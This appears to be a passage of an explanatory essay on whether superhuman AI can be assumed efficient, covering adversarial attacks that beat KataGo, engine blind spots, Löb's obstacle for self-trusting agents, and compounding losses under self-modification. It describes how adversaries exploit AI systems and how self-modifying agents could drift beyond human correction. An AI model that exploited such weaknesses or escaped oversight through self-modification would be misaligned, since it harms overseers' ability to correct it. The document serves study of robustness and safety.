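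The reply defends efficiency as something we should expect from enough cognitive power and as a way to tell a superintelligence from a company. It adds that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This seems to conflict with the article, in which chess programs are superhuman without being efficient relative to the best human players.

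The commenter seems right about danger, since an AI that could shut down a country's power stations would be dangerous even if people could predict some of its mistakes. But efficiency matters to anyone who hopes to exploit those mistakes, because an efficient opponent wouldn't make any that they could foresee. It also matters to a forecaster who wants to rule out an action because he can see a better one. Research on Go has tested whether a program with superhuman play is efficient even within that one game.

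### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could feed any position to the network but had no access to the weights. It began with random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

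The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Because this looks like a technicality, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

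They repeated the training against the patched program, and this time the adversary found a weakness in ordinary play. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

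The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. If Bob is an amateur, he could expect to do well against it in KataGo's place, so his lower bound *v* is high. But KataGo wins less than 5% of these games. Against a top professional, *v* is close to zero and KataGo easily exceeds it. Bob's bound is wrong only against an opponent that has learned to exploit KataGo.

People can use the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same method against four other strong programs.

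KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals studied its play, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. A strong player in 2021 might have concluded that KataGo was efficient relative to every human. Arbital's claim that we can't find a modern chess program's bad habits is about people working without a machine's help, and in Go too a machine found the habit first. Once people had seen it, they could exploit it unaided, although KataGo hadn't changed. Failing to find an agent's mistakes is therefore good evidence of efficiency only if people have searched hard for them with the best tools they have.

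Alice's record can't settle this, as the drive to the airport shows. Suppose she obeys every detour sign, even crude fakes that Bob would recognise, and a fake sign cuts his chance of catching his flight to 0.10. If pranksters put one up on 2% of mornings, she still averages 0.98 × 0.905 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.889, well above the 0.80 Bob would get by driving himself. Her average falls below his only if fake signs appear on more than 13% of mornings. Her mistaken trips to the old terminal were limited by how often flights left from the new one, but someone who wants Bob to miss his flight and knows she obeys every sign can put up a fake one every day.

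### Repairs that stop one attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started with the ring attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

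Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design was to blame. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table includes the earlier results for comparison:

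| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence against the ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
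| The vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used a form of the ring attack. The rings differed in size and contents, but people find them all about equally easy to defend against. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what the rings have in common. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

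They also found a new kind of attack. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps, but did less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even received an input marking the moves the rule made illegal.

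The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough kinds of attack, or with methods that maintain a population of different players. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

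These results also limit what Bob can conclude from maximin. A perfect Go player would have a guarantee, like Alice's 0.575 in the conflict over the two roads. A player's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent can push it below that guarantee. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go, but a successful adversary shows that it is at least a certain size, which for KataGo was very large. A record of beating professionals is good evidence about KataGo's results against players who try to win in the usual ways, but it doesn't support a lower bound on its results against someone who can practise on a copy of it beforehand.

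### Chess positions that engines misjudge

Chess engines also make errors that people can see, though they lose far fewer games this way. Many of these errors involve a fortress, a position that the side with fewer pieces can hold forever. A person may see that the attacker can never break in, while an engine that searches move by move keeps finding new ways to shuffle its pieces and may go on counting its extra material as an advantage.

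*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero, an engine using a network that Monroe and Chalmers had trained, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position as seven points in its favor. A three-point lead corresponds to a winning probability of more than 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation stayed above three for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. The paper's largest network gave a draw a probability of 76% and picked the only move that saved the game.

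In another game, Leela advanced a pawn to trap one of Stockfish's rooks. Stockfish took several moves to evaluate its own position as worse, and it lost the game. So another very strong engine can steer Stockfish into positions it misjudges.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which also learned by playing against itself, has similar trouble. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested a lightly trained version of it on 53 positions that people had collected to confuse computers, including many fortresses. People can solve most puzzles of this kind, but the program solved only 3.64% of the 53, even after simulating a million lines of play for each.

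Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and its score rose to 96%. When they held back some positions for testing, it solved 88% of them after practising on the others. But when it practised on one puzzle and they tested it on another of a different type, it solved only 12%. AlphaZero could therefore learn to play these positions, but similar ones had almost never come up in its games against itself.

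One remedy is to use a team of AlphaZero players, most of them with an extra reward for playing differently from the rest. Such a team solved more puzzles than a single AlphaZero and was about 50 Elo points stronger in ordinary games, which suggests that the players had partly different blind spots. People who play much worse than an engine can also help it, because they make different mistakes.

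These engines date from 2023 and 2024, and newer versions may judge the same positions correctly. Zahavy and colleagues note that positions that confuse engines have become rarer. But AlphaZero's poor score on an unfamiliar type of puzzle suggests that fixing known positions one by one would leave others that engines still misjudge. An ordinary player can still rely on the bound in positions like those an engine has practised on. He has reason to doubt it when the board looks like a composed puzzle, or when one side has far more pieces but no way to make progress.

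An observer can sometimes detect an error without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives examples in which Leela's evaluations of chess positions violate logical rules. For instance, if neither side can castle, a position and its left-right mirror image are equally good, so an engine that rates them differently must be wrong about at least one. A beginner could spot this, but he wouldn't know which rating to correct or whether the mistake affected the engine's choice of move, so he couldn't use it to find a better move. A failed check gives a forecaster reason to trust the engine's estimates less, but it doesn't by itself show that the engine would do worse than the forecaster's best plan.

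### AI systems that do many kinds of work

General AI systems face more varied tasks than a board game offers, so a good average can hide more failures. Tseng and colleagues note that large language models, like Go programs, fail badly on inputs designed to trick them, and they expect robustness to be even harder in open-ended work than in Go. A general system can also fall short of Bob's bound when nobody is trying to trick it. For example, a model might complete 80% of the tasks that would take a skilled person three hours, but only half of those that would take 16 hours.

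Someone who needs higher reliability would have to give the model much shorter tasks. If its success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about four minutes or less. A different curve would give a different figure, but success on half of the long tasks is weak evidence that the model will almost always succeed on shorter ones.

Suppose Bob could complete a certain three-hour task with probability 0.95, and a model succeeds at such tasks 80% of the time. His lower bound for the model would be too high, even if the model also completes half of the 16-hour tasks. He should therefore compare himself with the model on the kind of task he has in mind. He can't tell from these figures whether he could have predicted the failures. A model that failed one task in five at random would be unreliable, but it would have no weakness he could name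 in advance.

The results also depend on what we count as the agent. According to Zahavy and colleagues, AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it picks moves from its network without searching ahead. The nine-round version of KataGo lost most of its games to one adversary when it used 512 search steps, but very few when it used 4,096. If Bob could usually beat that adversary himself, his bound would fail for KataGo at 512 steps and roughly hold at 4,096. An agent's position includes its resources, so a forecast for KataGo, or for a general AI system, is incomplete until Bob specifies how much computation it can do before it acts and which tools it has.

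## Approving a successor whose actions cannot be foreseen

Bob could learn about Alice from her earlier drives, but if he is designing her himself, there are none, and he has to decide from the design alone whether she will do at least as well as his own best plan. He has the same problem if he rewrites part of himself, because he has to trust a later version whose thinking he can't yet follow.

According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, a designer in this position must approve the design without knowing the new agent's exact choices. Deep Blue's programmers did this, relying on their knowledge of how it searched. The same issue arises in much smaller decisions, such as whether a chess program should think for another minute. The program doesn't know what it will think, but it should continue only if the extra thinking will help it win. Arbital calls reasoning about an agent under this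 limit Vingean reflection.

Bob therefore can't check Alice's routes one at a time. He can mention her actions only in statements that cover all of them, such as "whatever route she takes, she will first have shown that it serves the goal".

Standard decision theory is a poor model of such reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that it assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could work out its successor's choices in advance. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares instead study agents that rely on formal proofs. They think real agents are unlikely to act on proofs alone, but MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New report*, says they consider this the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

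Proofs are also attractive because an agent may modify itself many times. If it plans a million changes and wants a 99% chance that none of them goes wrong, each change can have only about a one in a hundred million chance of going wrong.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose Bob reasons in a formal system *S*, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic and lets a machine check every proof. He acts only when he has proved that the action is good, and he wants to build an Alice who follows the same rule. Let a route be good if it gives him at least a 0.80 chance of catching his flight. He would like to argue:

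1. Alice takes a route only if she has proved in *S* that it is good.
2. Whatever *S* proves is true.
3. So any route Alice takes is good.

Bob can verify the first line by reading her design, but he can't prove the second line in *S*. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013.

Löb's theorem (1955) shows that if a proof system *S* can prove "if *S* proves *A*, then *A* is true", then *S* can also prove *A*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't trust itself about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

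The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *S* proves "if *S* proves *A*, then *A* is true", but can't prove *A*. We can then add "*A* is false" to *S* without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system can prove that *S* has no proof of *A*, since otherwise *A* would be true. But *S* has no proof of *A* exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

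So Bob can prove "if *S* proves that the ring road is good, then it is good" only if he can prove that the ring road is good. He would need such a proof for every route Alice might take, including those he has never thought of.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes an even simpler case. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. When the assistant reports a proof of the statement the machine needs before it can act, the machine can't rely on the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the proof will turn out to be correct.

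Bob can complete his argument if he reasons in a stronger system, which is *S* plus the assumption that everything *S* proves is true. He can then approve an Alice who uses *S*. But Alice can only approve a successor who uses a weaker system than *S*. If Bob starts with ten such assumptions stacked on top of one another, his descendants run out of them after ten generations. A successor with a weaker proof system could still be a better driver, with better maps and a faster computer, but the limit is awkward for an agent that hopes to keep improving itself.

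An endless series of systems, each proving the next one sound, would never run out. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that all the systems in such a series have only nonstandard models. The ordinary natural numbers therefore don't satisfy the axioms of any of these systems, so each system proves something false about those numbers. An agent that trusted its later selves on this basis could put off a task forever, because every day it would prove that it will do the task on some later day.

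### Acting on weaker grounds than proof

Weaver first considers a simple repair, letting the machine act on a proof that a proof exists. This works for the assistant's report but not for some general claims. Suppose Bob needs a driver that can cope with every possible pattern of traffic, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. He might prove that, for each pattern, *S* has a proof that the driver copes with it, and still be unable to prove that the driver copes with all of them.

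Weaver's own solution relies on assertible statements, which are statements with a perfect rational justification. Weaver constructs a system that can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The system has no general principle for inferring *A* from "*A* is assertible", so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, nor does it prove that such a statement is assertible. Bob could then act once he has proved that the claim about traffic is assertible. This works well for an assistant who only reports proofs, but letting the assistant act as well is harder to justify.

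*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when they allow statements that refer to themselves. The paper offers two logics that allow such statements and remain consistent.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for limited searches too. But this version can help copies of a program rely on one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other player will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When two copies meet, finding such a proof would make both cooperate, which would make the proved statement true. The theorem implies that both copies find a proof and cooperate if the limit is high enough.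 Bob can't use this to choose a road, because proving that the ring road is good doesn't reduce the traffic on it.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because both start from assumed probabilities. A flawless proof that a plan for the drive has a 0.80 chance of success may still depend on Bob's estimate that the bridge is open with probability 0.7. The objection is right about traffic forecasts, but proofs are more useful for questions about Alice's program, such as whether she checks a route before taking it.

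### Trusting one's later probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is only fairly confident in its successor may therefore avoid the obstacle.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares these probabilities to share prices that change each day as a slow process proves more theorems. The prices don't have to be perfect, but no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

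Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its later self. Its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement a probability above *p*, is about *p* or more. This resembles the condition for total trust. But the result holds only approximately and in the long run, and as Demski and colleagues point out, the reasoner's early probabilities can be almost anything. The result also concerns beliefs, so Bob can't yet infer from it whether Alice will choose well.

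Demski and colleagues study choices, asking when an agent would not want to modify its later self. They give preliminary proofs for versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. The proof is easy if the agent chooses its whole plan at once and its results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. But such an agent has already worked out all its later choices, so it isn't trusting a successor it can't predict.

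The more interesting theorem covers an agent that makes each choice separately and knows only what rule it will use later. The theorem needs several strong assumptions, including that each self-modification can change only one other choice and that the agent's choices don't work against each other. The second assumption can fail if, for example, the agent presses a button twice and forgets the first press, earning $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red now, so it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

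The agent must also expect "whichever action my later calculation picks" to be worth at least as much as the best particular action it can consider now. This assumption is nearly the same as the lower bound, with the agent's later self in Alice's place, so the theorem largely assumes what Bob wants to establish. Demski and colleagues think the assumption almost violates the principle that the later choice is unpredictable. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

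*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption by allowing an error of up to *ε* in the value the agent expects from its later choice. The error does not grow in the proof, so the agent never expects to gain more than *ε* from a modification. To remove even that incentive, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

### Automatic checks on improvements

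An agent could also submit each proposed update to an automatic check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no check that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose a program that outputs 1 is better than one that outputs 0, and the current program outputs 0. A proposed replacement runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check therefore either accepts a program that is no better or rejects one that is better. A randomized check can't keep its chance of error at or below one third in every case either.

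Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, a classical theorem in computing. The result rules out a safe check that accepts every improvement. A safe check is still possible, since one that rejects every update never accepts a bad one.

Guarantees are possible again if the check only has to compare a limited number of programs on tests of limited length, because it can run all the tests. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score. Suppose Bob tests each new version of Alice by seeing how far she drives in ten minutes. Each version might carry less petrol than the last, which makes the car lighter and faster, until she has too little to reach the airport.

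In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every self-modification should come with a proof, so that designers can still prove properties of the system as it changes. This seems to avoid Löb's obstacle if a fixed checker examines each proof, because then nobody has to trust unseen proofs. But the checker can guarantee only the properties that the designers thought to specify.

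### Small errors and large later losses

In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges each change by its current goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak asked what happens if the agent is slightly less than perfectly rational.

In the model, the agent chooses an action at each step and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will use at the next step. It can switch to any policy it can name, switching has no direct effect on the world or its utility, and no human can correct the agent. Each step gives it between 0 and 1 units of utility, and it values utility one step later at a fraction *γ* of utility now. Its total discounted utility from any step onward is therefore at most 1/(1 − *γ*). Its initial choice, including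 the policies that follow from it, can fall short of the best possible total by at most *ε*.

Suppose that by step *t* the agent has changed so much that it will lose *δ* of the utility still available. From the first step, that loss counts for only *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ*, and the agent may overlook it if this is no more than *ε*. So in the worst case, the expected loss at step *t* can be about:

min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*))

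With *γ* = 0.9, the most the agent can get is 10. If *ε* is 0.1, 1% of that, the loss could be 0.82 at step 21, 6.8 at step 41 and the full 10 at step 45. For example, the agent could approve a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and does nothing useful afterwards, because at the outset the agent values everything from step 45 onwards at less than 0.1. Making the agent ten times more accurate would delay the total loss by only 22 steps.

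By contrast, an agent that couldn't modify itself and stayed within 0.1 of the best at every step could never lose more than 0.1 from any step onward. Mistaken knowledge doesn't cause this growth either. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2, whether at step 1 or step 45. If the error of 0.01 is in its probabilities instead, the limit is about 1.65. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best according to its nearly correct knowledge, so it won't adopt a policy that looks worse to it.

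Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, which not every such agent would reach. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future, so anyone who discounts it as steeply loses only *ε*. The danger is to people who care about the later steps for their own sake and made the agent discount them only because planning far ahead is too hard.

Losses can also accumulate without discounting if each new agent chooses the next. Overestimating Alice's chance of success by 1% barely matters when Bob forecasts a single drive, but if each of 50 successors is 1% less likely to succeed than the one before, a chance of 0.80 falls to 0.48. Bob could take back the keys if his confidence in Alice fell below the threshold for letting her drive, but an agent that has replaced itself is no longer there to reverse its decision.

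Regular outside checks would limit the damage. In the example with *γ* = 0.9, if someone restored a policy within 0.1 of the best once every ten steps, the expected loss would peak at about 0.26 just before each repair. But that person would have to recognise such a policy, which becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable than they are.
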